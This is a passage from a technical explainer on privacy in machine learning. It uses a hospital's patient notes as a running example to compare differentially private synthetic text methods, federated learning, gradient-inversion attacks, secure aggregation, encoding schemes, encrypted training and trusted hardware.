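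The argument is convincing against an unqualified claim that a model is private. It is much weaker against a hospital's promise to limit only what the model reveals from its patients' notes, because that promise is true and useful. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully selected text or on data whose owners have consented. Google cites their concern as a reason for training VaultGemma privately from the start. But a sequence-level guarantee would offer Peter W. little protection if his number appeared on many web pages.

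Tramèr and colleagues also question whether the reported gains would hold for sensitive data. Every category in CIFAR-10, a common test for private training, also appears in ImageNet, which researchers often use for pretraining. The model CLIP scored 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without any fine-tuning, so a high score there shows little about learning from private data. Medical data may be less familiar to a model trained on the web. In later work on chest X-rays, however, models with public pretraining and private fine-tuning came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence against their concern, but note that the researchers didn't compare these models with a private one trained from scratch.

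Tramèr and colleagues' remaining objection is that the best pretrained models are too large for phones, so people have to send their data to a cloud company to use them. Protecting the people in the training data could then expose the model's users. Tramèr and colleagues have since acknowledged that capable small models now exist, which reduces this problem.

### When private data resemble the pretraining data

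Marek and colleagues mainly asked whether fine-tuning data leak more if they resemble the pretraining data. They mostly used Pythia 1B, a model pretrained on the Pile. For similar data, they fine-tuned it on books from its training set, and on books, computer code and Enron emails from the same sources that had been held back from training. For different data, they used chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles. A measure of the distance between datasets confirmed this grouping, although the dialogues were only slightly further from the Pile than the emails were.

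The researchers then ran membership inference using a second model, which they had fine-tuned the same way on other records from the same dataset. The table gives the average AUC.

| What fine-tuning changed | Similar data, ε = 8 | Different data, ε = 8 | Similar data, ε = 0.1 | Different data, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial inputs (prefix-tuning) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Small corrections (LoRA) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
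| All parameters | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Direct overlap made almost no difference. At ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.76 for books the model had already trained on and 0.77 for books it hadn't. Marek and colleagues conclude that similarity to the pretraining data, rather than direct overlap with it, increases the risk.

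The evidence for this is mixed. At ε = 8, the gap between the averages comes entirely from prefix-tuning. Without it, the averages would be 0.74 for similar data and 0.76 for different data. When the researchers changed only the last layer, different data leaked considerably more.

A bigger problem is that most of the average AUCs at ε = 0.1 are above $e^{0.1}/(1+e^{0.1})$, or about 0.525, which is the most a record-level guarantee allows if δ is negligible. One average is 0.75. Either the training didn't achieve ε = 0.1, or the attack detected some other difference between the two groups of records, which could happen, for example, if related passages all fell on the same side of the split. The researchers recommend ε below 0.1 for sensitive data, but these results are a weak basis for choosing a threshold.

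The attack also required a model fine-tuned on similar private records, which an outsider would rarely have for a hospital's notes. When Marek and colleagues used only the public Pythia model for comparison, the average AUC at ε = 8 fell to 0.55 for similar data and 0.51 for different data.

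## Training on synthetic data made from private records

Every model that the hospital trains privately on its notes adds to the privacy loss. The hospital could instead use the notes once, to make synthetic notes, and train all its later models on those. Engineers could read the synthetic notes, and the hospital could share them with other hospitals. Whether that is safe depends on how the hospital makes the synthetic notes.

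### Synthetic notes that are real

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a language model on its 10,000 notes in the ordinary way, samples 10,000 new notes from it and publishes them. If the model has memorised Ruth Adler's discharge summary, one of the synthetic notes may be a word-for-word copy, which anyone could then read without having to extract it from the model.

Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data are inherently private a "common and dangerous misconception". Language models sometimes copy training text without being asked to. At the 1.9% rate Lee and colleagues measured for a model trained on data that had not been deduplicated, 10,000 synthetic notes of 400 tokens each would contain about 76,000 copied tokens.

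Rewriting each record with a language model may not remove traces of the original either. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, tested an earlier method that repeatedly rewrites a text to hide who wrote it while keeping it useful. They applied it to Reddit posts about financial hardship and trained a small model on the rewritten posts. They then attacked the model to distinguish the original posts from posts that had not been rewritten. The attack reached an AUC of 0.78, although the model had never trained on an original post.

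The test was noisy, however. In the same experiments, some models learned almost nothing because the synthetic text they trained on was so poor. Attacks on those models should have scored about 0.5, but the scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. The score of 0.78 is well outside that range, but small differences in this test mean little.

The hospital can't confirm that synthetic notes are private just by reading them. A synthetic note about a woman with HIV could resemble Ruth Adler's by coincidence or be a close paraphrase of it. Deleting synthetic notes that resemble real ones catches word-for-word copies, but the choice of which to delete also depends on the real notes. If the process that generates the notes is differentially private, the guarantee covers the whole synthetic dataset and, because differential privacy is immune to post-processing, every model anyone trains on it.

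The hospital could also ask a public model to write discharge notes without using any real ones. The generated notes would reveal nothing about its patients, but they might not look much like its own notes. A private method is only worth using if it produces better training data than the public model does.

### Fine-tuning a generator with DP-SGD

The most direct private method is to fine-tune the generator with DP-SGD. The hospital puts a short label in front of each note, such as "Department: cardiology", and trains the model to continue the label with the note. It can then prompt the model with labels to sample as many notes as it likes, though extra notes improve later models less and less. To give each department its true share of the notes, the hospital has to treat those shares as public or add noise to them.

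According to Ponomareva and colleagues, this method gives the best text when there are more than about 10,000 private records and enough computing power, so the hospital is on the borderline. They also report that LoRA produces considerably better synthetic text than training all the parameters. Du and colleagues' experiments on private fine-tuning in general did not show this advantage. Most research has generated texts of at most a few hundred tokens, but discharge notes can be much longer. Synthetic texts also tend to be shorter than the real ones.

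### Private Evolution

DP-SGD requires access to the model's weights, which companies don't provide for many of the most capable models. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced a method for images, called Private Evolution, that needs only a model's outputs. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text. For the hospital, it would work like this:

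1. A public model writes a large pool of candidate notes from general prompts.
2. The hospital converts every candidate and every real note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Each real note casts one vote for the nearest candidate.
4. The software adds Gaussian noise to each candidate's total and keeps the candidates with the highest totals.
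5. The public model writes variations of the winners, either by rephrasing them or by filling in words that the software has blanked out. The winners and their variations form the next pool, and the voting starts again.

Suppose ten real notes vote on four candidates, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the software keeps two candidates.

| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy total | Result |
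|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly man with pneumonia | 6 | −1.4 | 4.6 | Kept |
| Woman with heart failure | 3 | +0.9 | 3.9 | Kept |
| Boy with a broken wrist | 0 | +1.7 | 1.7 | Dropped |
| Woman with HIV | 1 | −2.3 | −1.3 | Dropped |

The only vote for the HIV candidate came from Ruth Adler's note. Without it, the noisy total would have been −2.3, and the same two candidates would have won. Her note can change one total by 1, so μ is 1/2 for this round. Ten rounds give a μ of $\sqrt{10}/2 \approx 1.6$, or an ε of about 7.5 at δ = 0.00001. With 10,000 notes, popular candidates could receive hundreds of votes, so the hospital could add far more noise and get a much smaller ε.

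To protect whole patients rather than single notes, the hospital can scale down the votes of anyone with several notes so that the squares of that person's votes add up to at most 1. If Ruth Adler's ten notes chose ten different candidates, each note would count for about 0.32 of a vote.

Xie and colleagues compared Private Evolution with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 2 and 4, using versions of GPT-2 to generate the text. Private Evolution did about as well or better in some cases, and stronger public models improved it further. The advantage was sometimes much larger for images. Ponomareva and colleagues report that, on small everyday photographs, Private Evolution reached an image quality at ε = 0.67 that earlier methods had reached only at an ε of about 32.

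The method works less well when the private data are unfamiliar to the public model. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example that repeatedly paraphrasing a pizzeria review from the first pool is unlikely to produce a review of a Japanese restaurant. In the image experiments, a classifier trained on synthetic medical images was 79.6% accurate at an ε of about 7.6, compared with 91.1% for a method that used private fine-tuning at ε = 10.

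A larger privacy budget doesn't solve this problem. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the noise altogether raised one measure of Private Evolution's usefulness only from 27.9% to 28.6%. The method was limited mainly by what the public model proposed. Better prompts would help, but someone has to write them without reading the private notes, because otherwise the prompts may reveal information that ε doesn't cover.

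### Private prediction

Private prediction applies privacy protection as the model generates each token. The hospital puts real notes into, say, 100 separate prompts, each asking for a similar note. The model scores every possible next token once for each prompt. The software averages each token's scores, picks a token at random with a preference for high averages, adds it to all 100 prompts and repeats.

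Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, use the randomness that language models already have when they choose a token. In a simple version, the software limits each score to between $-c$ and $c$ and picks token $v$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(v)\right),$$

where $s_i(v)$ is the limited score from prompt $i$, $n$ is the number of prompts, and a higher temperature $T$ makes the choice more random. This is an example of the exponential mechanism, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with differential privacy.

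Removing one prompt's scores changes each average by at most $c/n$, so ε for one token is at most $2c/(nT)$. With 100 prompts, $c = 10$ and $T = 1$, this bound is 0.2. For a note of 200 tokens, adding the per-token bounds gives a total ε of 40, while more careful accounting gives a little under 8 at δ = 0.00001. The hospital can write the next synthetic note from 100 other real notes without raising this total, because each real note still affects only one synthetic note.

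The method therefore needs many real notes for each synthetic one. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private records yield about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens at ε = 10. At that rate, the hospital would get about 250 short notes. Amin and colleagues generated thousands of examples from larger datasets, whereas earlier researchers using private prediction had reported fewer than ten at reasonable privacy levels.

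Amin and colleagues also avoid using up the privacy budget on predictable tokens. The software privately checks whether a public model would have made much the same prediction, and uses the private notes only if it wouldn't. This helps most with structured data, such as forms, where much of the text is always the same. Ponomareva and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting with a simpler version without this check.

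### Training the generator with a private reward

Private Evolution leaves the public model unchanged, whereas *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Microsoft, uses noisy votes to train it by reinforcement learning. The model writes a batch of texts, and software inside the organisation measures how similar each one is to every private record. The software caps these similarities, sums them for each text, adds noise and returns the average as a reward, so the model never receives a private record.

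Similarity alone was a poor reward, because the model could raise it without writing more useful text. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate how well each text followed its prompt, and gave no reward to texts with low ratings. In a test without noise, removing this check raised the average similarity to real medical abstracts from 0.47 to 0.56, but lowered the accuracy of a GPT-2 model trained on the synthetic abstracts from 38.3% to 36.9%.

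The table shows how often GPT-2 correctly predicted the next token of real text after training on different data, with ε = 1 for the private methods. Each training set had 2,000 records, except the meetings set, which had 700.

| Private data | Synthetic, no private data used | Synthetic, Private Evolution | Synthetic, DP-RFT | Real records with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 33.0% | 34.6% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
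| BBC news articles | 33.5% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 39.3% |
| Chatbot conversations | 33.0% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Meeting transcripts | 24.0% | 34.0% | 33.4% | 42.1% |

Private data helped a lot with chatbot conversations but hardly at all with news, where Private Evolution did worse than using no private data. Training GPT-2 directly on the real records with DP-SGD gave the best results throughout. With BERT-small, a much smaller model that the researchers had to adapt to this task, DP-RFT beat DP-SGD when both used the same number of records. DP-SGD was slightly ahead again when it used all 75,316 medical abstracts, at 17.6% compared with 16.8%.

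It is also unclear how much of DP-RFT's improvement came from the private records. With batches of 128 texts and ε = 1, Xu and colleagues' formula gives the noise in each reward a standard deviation of about 0.003 for the medical abstracts and about 0.37 for the 725 meeting transcripts. The noise for the meetings is almost as large as the average similarity, yet accuracy on them was 33.4% with noise and 33.0% without. Much of the gain on meetings may come from GPT-4o's ratings, which use no private data.

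### Turning noisy averages into text

Pang and colleagues generate synthetic text without needing votes. They group the private records by meaning, add noise to each group's average embedding, and turn the noisy averages into text. They do this last step with a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In each round, the software generates several versions and keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the noisy average.

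After training on such text at ε = 1, BERT-small predicted 32.7% of the tokens in real medical abstracts correctly, close to the 34.6% it reached when trained on real abstracts without privacy protection. With the same diffusion model as the generator, Private Evolution reached 22.2% and DP-SGD 25.5%. With their usual generators, they reached 27.9% and 31.1%. These scores aren't comparable with the BERT-small results from Xu and colleagues, who trained only its last layer.

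The diffusion model's training data may have included those medical abstracts. To rule this out, Pang and colleagues also used reviews of scientific papers that appeared after the models' release, and trained a classifier to predict each review's rating. The classifier scored 24.9% with their method and 20.1% with DP-SGD. With a second diffusion model, DP-SGD scored slightly higher, at 29.2% compared with 28.7%. So part of their method's advantage on the medical abstracts could come from earlier exposure to them.

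*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to texts that stay on many people's devices. Each device computes an embedding of its text and uses a public rule to assign the embedding to one of many small regions. Randomly selected devices report their regions in encrypted form, and a server discards any region with too few reports. In the remaining regions, each selected device adds noise to its embedding and splits the result into two shares that are meaningless on their own. Two servers each add up one set of shares and combine only the totals. This protects people as long as the servers don't collude.

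Each device takes part in at most two short exchanges, whereas Private Evolution would need it to vote in every round. However, the system is less accurate than Private Evolution under a strict privacy guarantee. Bao and colleagues simulated it on a single machine and trained classifiers to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. At ε = 4, their best result was 35%, compared with 49% for Private Evolution, 63% for real reviews without privacy and 20% for guessing. At ε = 8, their best result was 46%, compared with 51% for Private Evolution.

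### A guarantee that covers only one step

Ma and Rajtmajer's own method starts from individual records. Software masks details such as phone numbers, and a model writes five summaries of each record. The software scores each summary by its similarity to the original, adds noise to the scores and keeps the summary with the highest noisy score. A public model then writes new texts based on that summary, and filters remove those that seem too close to the originals or too easy to predict.

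The noise limits only what the choice among the five versions reveals. If all five versions of Ruth Adler's note mention HIV, the chosen version will too, regardless of the noise. One of the later filters also compares the new texts with the original records without adding noise. The stated ε therefore doesn't apply to the published texts.

At a stated ε of 1, a model trained on the new method's synthetic text correctly predicted 36.2% of the next words in Reddit posts, compared with 5.9% for a model trained on text from a DP-SGD generator. Both methods used the small model DistilGPT2 to write the text. The two figures come from very different levels of protection, so they don't show that the new method makes better use of the same privacy budget.

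### Choosing a method

| Method | Who handles raw records | Access to the generator | Amount of text | Rare content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD generator | Whoever trains it | Weights | Unlimited | Weakened by clipping and noise |
| Private Evolution | Only the hospital | Text replies | Usually no more texts than real records | Lost if it gets few votes or the model never proposes it |
| Private prediction | Whoever runs the model | Token scores | Few, short texts | Outweighed by common content in the average |
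| DP-RFT | Only the hospital | Weights | Unlimited | Discouraged if it resembles few records |
| Noisy averages from devices | Only each device | A model that turns embeddings into text | Unlimited, by paraphrasing | Deliberately dropped |

If the hospital can train on its own machines, letting the training software process raw notes is not a major obstacle, so a DP-SGD generator is the natural first choice. It is also the best option for text unlike anything in the public model's training data. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer Private Evolution if the hospital has fewer than about 5,000 notes or wants an ε below 1.

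No method preserves rare content well, because the privacy guarantee requires that no single record have much influence on the output. DP-RFT rewards similarity to the average record, and Xu and colleagues found that the chatbot conversations it generated were less varied than Private Evolution's. With private prediction, grouping similar notes in the same batch makes the output more representative. Bao and colleagues treat the loss of rare texts as extra protection. In their main experiments, they count a text as rare if fewer than 100 others, out of about a million, are close to it in meaning. At that threshold, a disease that affected 60 of a hospital's patients would probably disappear from the hospital's synthetic notes.

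### Synthetic instructions and deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots want to train them on real users' requests. Contractors paid to talk to an assistant tend to speak more clearly, censor themselves more and resemble each other more than real users do. But real requests can contain anything from medical symptoms to confidential documents. Instead of training on these requests directly, a company can generate artificial ones from them with differential privacy and have an existing model write the answers.

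Google researchers Yu, Kairouz and colleagues developed a two-step version of this in 2024. A generator with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with DP-SGD, first produces a large pool of synthetic requests. The software then groups these by meaning and counts how many real requests are closest to each group. It adds noise to the counts and selects synthetic requests from the groups with the highest counts, in proportion to those counts. The noise distorts the counts less than it would if they were for individual texts, because more real requests match each group. Both steps use the real requests, so they share the privacy budget. For a total ε of 10, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest allocating 9 to the generator and 1 to the counts.

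Bao and colleagues tested their method on a public collection of instructions for language models. At ε = 4, its synthetic texts included close matches for 71% of the common instructions, compared with 60% for Private Evolution. The measure excluded uncommon instructions, which the method is designed to drop.

In April 2025, Apple described a deployed system similar to Private Evolution. Apple writes artificial emails and sends their embeddings to devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of its recent emails, which never leave the device, and reports which artificial email is closest, with noise added. Apple learns which artificial emails are matched most often across devices and can write variations of them for another round.

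Microsoft maintains an open-source library for Private Evolution. Xu and colleagues explain that regulations may forbid people from looking at private records or entering them into a language model, which rules out DP-SGD and private prediction but not voting. They tested the method on public datasets in place of private ones, so their results don't show how well it works on customers' data.

Whatever the method, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend testing each synthetic dataset for leaks before anyone trains on it, and tracking which systems use it.

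## Training without pooling the raw records

Hospitals can share synthetic notes instead of their records. They can also train one model together while each keeps its own notes. Several methods allow this, and they differ in what the company coordinating the training can see.

### Federated averaging with three hospitals

The standard algorithm for federated learning is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for phones. Suppose Ruth Adler's hospital (A) has 10,000 notes and joins with hospital B, which has 6,000, and hospital C, which has 4,000. Each round has four steps:

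1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. With millions of phones, it would pick a random sample of them.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own notes, often for several epochs.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which lists how much each parameter changed.
4. The server averages the updates, giving each hospital a weight proportional to its number of notes, and applies the average to the model.

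For a parameter that starts the round at 2.00, this might give:

| Hospital | Notes | Weight | Change | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| B | 6,000 | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 4,000 | 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.08 |

The weighted changes add up to 0.15, so the next round starts at 2.15.

The hospitals could instead send one gradient per round, but that takes more rounds, which is a problem for devices with slow connections, such as phones. McMahan and colleagues found that longer local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging works because all participants start each round from the same model. When the researchers averaged two models that had started from different random parameters, the result was much worse than either model.

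### Reconstructing records from an update

A hospital computes its update from its notes, so the update can reveal what the notes contain. A very simple model might count the words in a note and multiply each count by a weight. The gradient for each weight is then the word's count times a number that is the same for every word. If a note contains "HIV" twice, "fever" once and "asthma" never, the three gradients might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Anyone who sees these gradients can tell which words the note contains. McMahan and colleagues pointed this out in a footnote to their original paper.

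Leakage from model updates was also a practical problem. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the model that suggests the next word in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. They used the updates to recover, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed, and largely recovered their order too.

Large language models are harder to attack because a batch mixes the gradients of many tokens. But a linear layer's gradient has the form $A^\top G$, as in ghost clipping, so each column is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs for the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, these sums fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. An attacker can test which tokens have inputs in that part and, in models that read from left to right, rebuild each text one token at a time.

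*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) searches this space by gradual adjustment instead of testing each word, which makes the attack less sensitive to rounding and noise. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, then looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) has the strongest recent results for images. In all the results below, the attacker only observes a gradient and doesn't interfere with training.

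| Attack | Private data | Records in batch | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalikman and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | 16-token Wikipedia passages | 1 | 98.8 (tokens) |
| Same | Same | 8 | 92.2 (tokens) |
| Li and Li, GPT-J 6B | Film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 4 | 89.3 (tokens in order) |
| Same | Same | 16 | 76.4 (tokens in order) |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | ImageNet photographs | Up to 128 | 94–100% of images, exactly |

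The text scores are ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with the original from 0 to 100. On the film reviews, an earlier attack called DAGER scored only 31.6 with 16 records. Li and Li recovered some text even from batches of 128 and from updates that combined several local training steps.

These batches are still far smaller than hospital A's 10,000 notes, and a full epoch of local training mixes them further. A phone with a few dozen messages is a much easier target. A dishonest server can also manipulate the model's parameters. *Cutting Through Privacy* describes an attack on classifiers that uses this to recover the participants' data perfectly, whatever the batch size.

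Kalikman and colleagues also tested their attack on gradients with added random noise. At a noise level that hardly affected the accuracy of fine-tuning, the attack still scored 71.1 on a single passage, but only 19.4 on a batch of eight. They describe these as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by differential privacy. However, they didn't clip the gradients or calculate ε, so the attack doesn't show that a real guarantee failed.

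### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation lets it compute that sum without seeing the individual updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues published the first practical version for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017).

To get a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its change by its number of notes. In the example, this gives 2,000 for A, −600 for B and 1,600 for C. Each pair of hospitals then secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 9,999, called a mask. One member of the pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose the masks are 7,310 for A and B, 2,845 for A and C, and 5,120 for B and C. The arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, as a clock does at 12.

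| Hospital | Value | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | +7,310 + 2,845 | 2,155 |
| B | −600 | −7,310 + 5,120 | 7,210 |
| C | 1,600 | −2,845 − 5,120 | 3,635 |
| Sum | 3,000 | 0 | 13,000, which wraps to 3,000 |

Dividing 3,000 by the 20,000 notes gives the same average change of 0.15. A masked value reveals nothing by itself, because every number from 0 to 9,999 was equally likely. In general, participant $u$ sends

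$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R,$$

where $x_u$ is its value, $s_{u,v}$ is the mask it shares with $v$, and $R$ is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. Real updates have millions of values, so each pair agrees on a short random seed and expands it into a mask for every parameter.

If hospital C loses its connection before sending its value, its pairwise masks no longer cancel. Each participant therefore splits its secret keys into shares beforehand and distributes them to the others, so that enough of them together can reconstruct its masks if it drops out. But if C's message was only late, the server could then remove the masks and read C's value. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, personal mask. The others help the server remove the personal masks of those whose messages arrived and the pairwise masks of those who dropped out, but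 never both for the same participant.

With 1,024 participants and about a million values each, the protocol required 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates openly. The original version needs a mask for every pair of participants. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each participant shares masks with only a few others, which reduces the server's overhead from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ participants.

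The server still learns the sum of the participants' updates. Bonawitz and colleagues note that it may discover that somebody in the group typed a particular word, but not who. Hiding the sender gives less protection to medical notes, because the text itself can identify the patient. According to *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), its attack could still recover all the data over enough rounds, though not necessarily which participant each record came from. An attacker who recovers a note that begins with Ruth Adler's name can identify her without knowing which hospital sent it.

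The protection also fails if B and C work together, because they can subtract their own values from the sum to obtain A's. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a dishonest server can get around secure aggregation without their help, however many participants there are, by sending them different models. For example, if B and C received models that always produced a gradient of zero, the sum would contain only A's update. The hospitals could block this version of the attack by checking that they all received the same model.

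### Training on scrambled records

Another idea is to scramble each record so that people can't read it but a model can still learn from it. A hospital could then send the scrambled records to a cloud company, which would train a model on them in the ordinary way.

*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for images, with hospitals as its first example. The method blends each private image with several others, some of them from a large public collection, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. If the four pixels at one position are 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.6, and their weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the blended value is 0.13. After the random flip, it is either 0.13 or −0.13. Each encoding uses a new random choice of images and signs.

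Huang and colleagues reported a minor loss of accuracy and argued that an attacker would have to solve a difficult computational problem. They also published a challenge for attackers, with 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images. They first ignored the signs of the pixel values, which removed almost all the protection the random flips gave. They then trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings contained the same private image, and used it to group the encodings. Each private image had about 50 encodings, each blended with different images, so they could treat the encodings as a system of equations and solve for the image they shared. Blending more images into each encoding made the attack stronger.

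The problem goes beyond InstaHide. Carlini and colleagues proved that if an encoded dataset can train a model that is right even 51% of the time, an attacker can do better than chance at telling apart the encodings of two datasets that differ in one record. The attacker's advantage is on the order of $1/n$ for a dataset of $n$ records. That is small for 10,000 notes, but good encryption makes it practically zero.

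A second theorem shows that the attacker has a much larger advantage when the scheme encodes records separately from their labels and the encodings are useful for many different tasks. Suppose a model could answer 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions about an encoded X-ray, each with equally common answers. Only about one X-ray in a million would have the same 20 answers, so an attacker could use them to match the encoding to its X-ray. The encoding can't prevent this without also hiding information the model needs.

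*NeuraCrypt* (2021) proposed that hospitals encode chest X-rays with a neural network that has secret random weights, then publish the encoded versions. Its developers acknowledged that their tests couldn't prove it was private, and two months later other researchers disputed its privacy in *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021).

More recent work has a weaker goal. In *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) calculate a minimum error for any attacker who tries to reconstruct an image from its encoding. The bound is higher when the encoding discards details that an attacker couldn't easily guess. They have tested it only on small images. They also acknowledge that a reconstruction with a large error can still reveal sensitive information; a blurry X-ray, for example, may still show a tumour.

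### Computing on encrypted notes

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. The hospital would encrypt its notes, keep the key, and have the cloud company train on the encrypted notes.

The main obstacle is speed. Each multiplication adds error to the encrypted values, and after a limited number of them the server has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping before it can continue. Some ordinary parts of a transformer also work badly under the encryption, so researchers replace them with simpler functions.

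Zhang, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *FELID* that they fine-tuned a two-layer transformer on encrypted data in 650 seconds per batch of 16 records, compared with 5,238 seconds for the previous best method. Accuracy was almost the same as without encryption. At this speed, one epoch on 10,000 notes would take almost five days, even if each note were only about 128 tokens long.

Encrypted training takes longer for larger models. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that a single training step for Llama 3.2 1B took nearly an hour (3,458 seconds) on a laptop graphics card. The server did only the calculations that used the model's public weights, and the data's owner did the rest. Encrypted training requires the least trust in the cloud company, but it is practical only for very small models and datasets.

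### Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and prevents the machine's operator from reading it. The processor decrypts the data only while working on it. Before sending any patient notes, a hospital can ask for an attestation, a hardware-signed report that identifies the software the environment has loaded, and check that this is the training program it agreed to.

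Confidential computing is much faster than homomorphic encryption, because the processor does ordinary arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models with more than 40 billion parameters on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The protection slowed training by 10% to 13%, entirely because the chips had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Running a finished model was 1% to 3% slower with suitable settings, but 30% to 40% slower with poor ones. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a similarly small slowdown of 4% to 8% for running models on older Nvidia chips.

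Neither result concerns the hardware's security. The hospital has to trust the chip makers and the software it has approved, and the hardware's protection has failed before. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access inserts a device between a computer's memory and its slot. Both work because the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. Fixing this requires new hardware.

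Guarded data centres are less exposed to such attacks, but the guarding helps little if the hospital doesn't trust the cloud company, because the company controls who gets into the building.

### The finished model can still memorise

As with in-house training, hiding the raw records doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. If each of the three hospitals computes one gradient on all its notes, the weighted average equals the gradient that a single computer would compute on all 20,000 notes. Training this way produces the same model as pooling the notes, apart from rounding, and that model memorises just as much. Masks, encryption and protected hardware don't change this, because they are designed to give the same result as an unprotected calculation.

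*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) points out that secure aggregation hides the messages between institutions but doesn't limit what the published result reveals about a donor.

### Adding noise centrally or on each device

Differential privacy can limit what the finished model reveals. In federated learning, the main question is who adds the noise.

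Suppose 10,000 phones each clip their update to a length of at most 1. With central differential privacy, the server sums the updates and adds noise to the total. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per parameter, dividing the total by 10,000 reduces that to 0.0001 in the average. The privacy guarantee is user-level if each person has one phone. But the server sees the updates before it adds the noise, unless secure aggregation or protected hardware hides them.

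With local differential privacy, each phone adds noise before sending its update, so nobody has to trust the server. If each of the 10,000 phones adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The noise in the average is then 0.01, or 100 times as much as before. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) gives this accumulation of noise as the reason local methods make models much less useful.

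Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each phone adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. That noise alone would be far too little to protect the phone's update, but the masks hide the individual updates, and the noise in the total again has a standard deviation of 1.

The three hospitals are far too few for a guarantee that covers whole hospitals, but each can run DP-SGD to protect its own notes or patients. Even if every hospital adds the full amount of noise, the total noise is only $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times as large as it would be if one trusted server added it. This factor grows with the number of participants, so local noise is practical for a few large institutions but reduces accuracy much more with thousands of phones.

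With secure aggregation, each hospital could instead add $1/\sqrt{3}$ of the noise, and the total would be the same as with a trusted server. If B and C then worked together, they could subtract their own updates and noise. Only A's share of the noise would then protect A's patients, so μ for that step would be 1.7 times as high as planned.

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a joint project in which pharmaceutical companies rejected differential privacy because the noise reduced accuracy. They relied instead on secure aggregation and legal agreements, and only the companies received the shared model. A dishonest member could still work out that some company had trained on a particular sample, but not which one, as long as all of them took part in every round. That may be acceptable for chemical compounds, but less so for Ruth Adler's record,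 because an attacker could learn that it was used in training even without knowing which hospital held it.

### How Google combined these methods in Gboard

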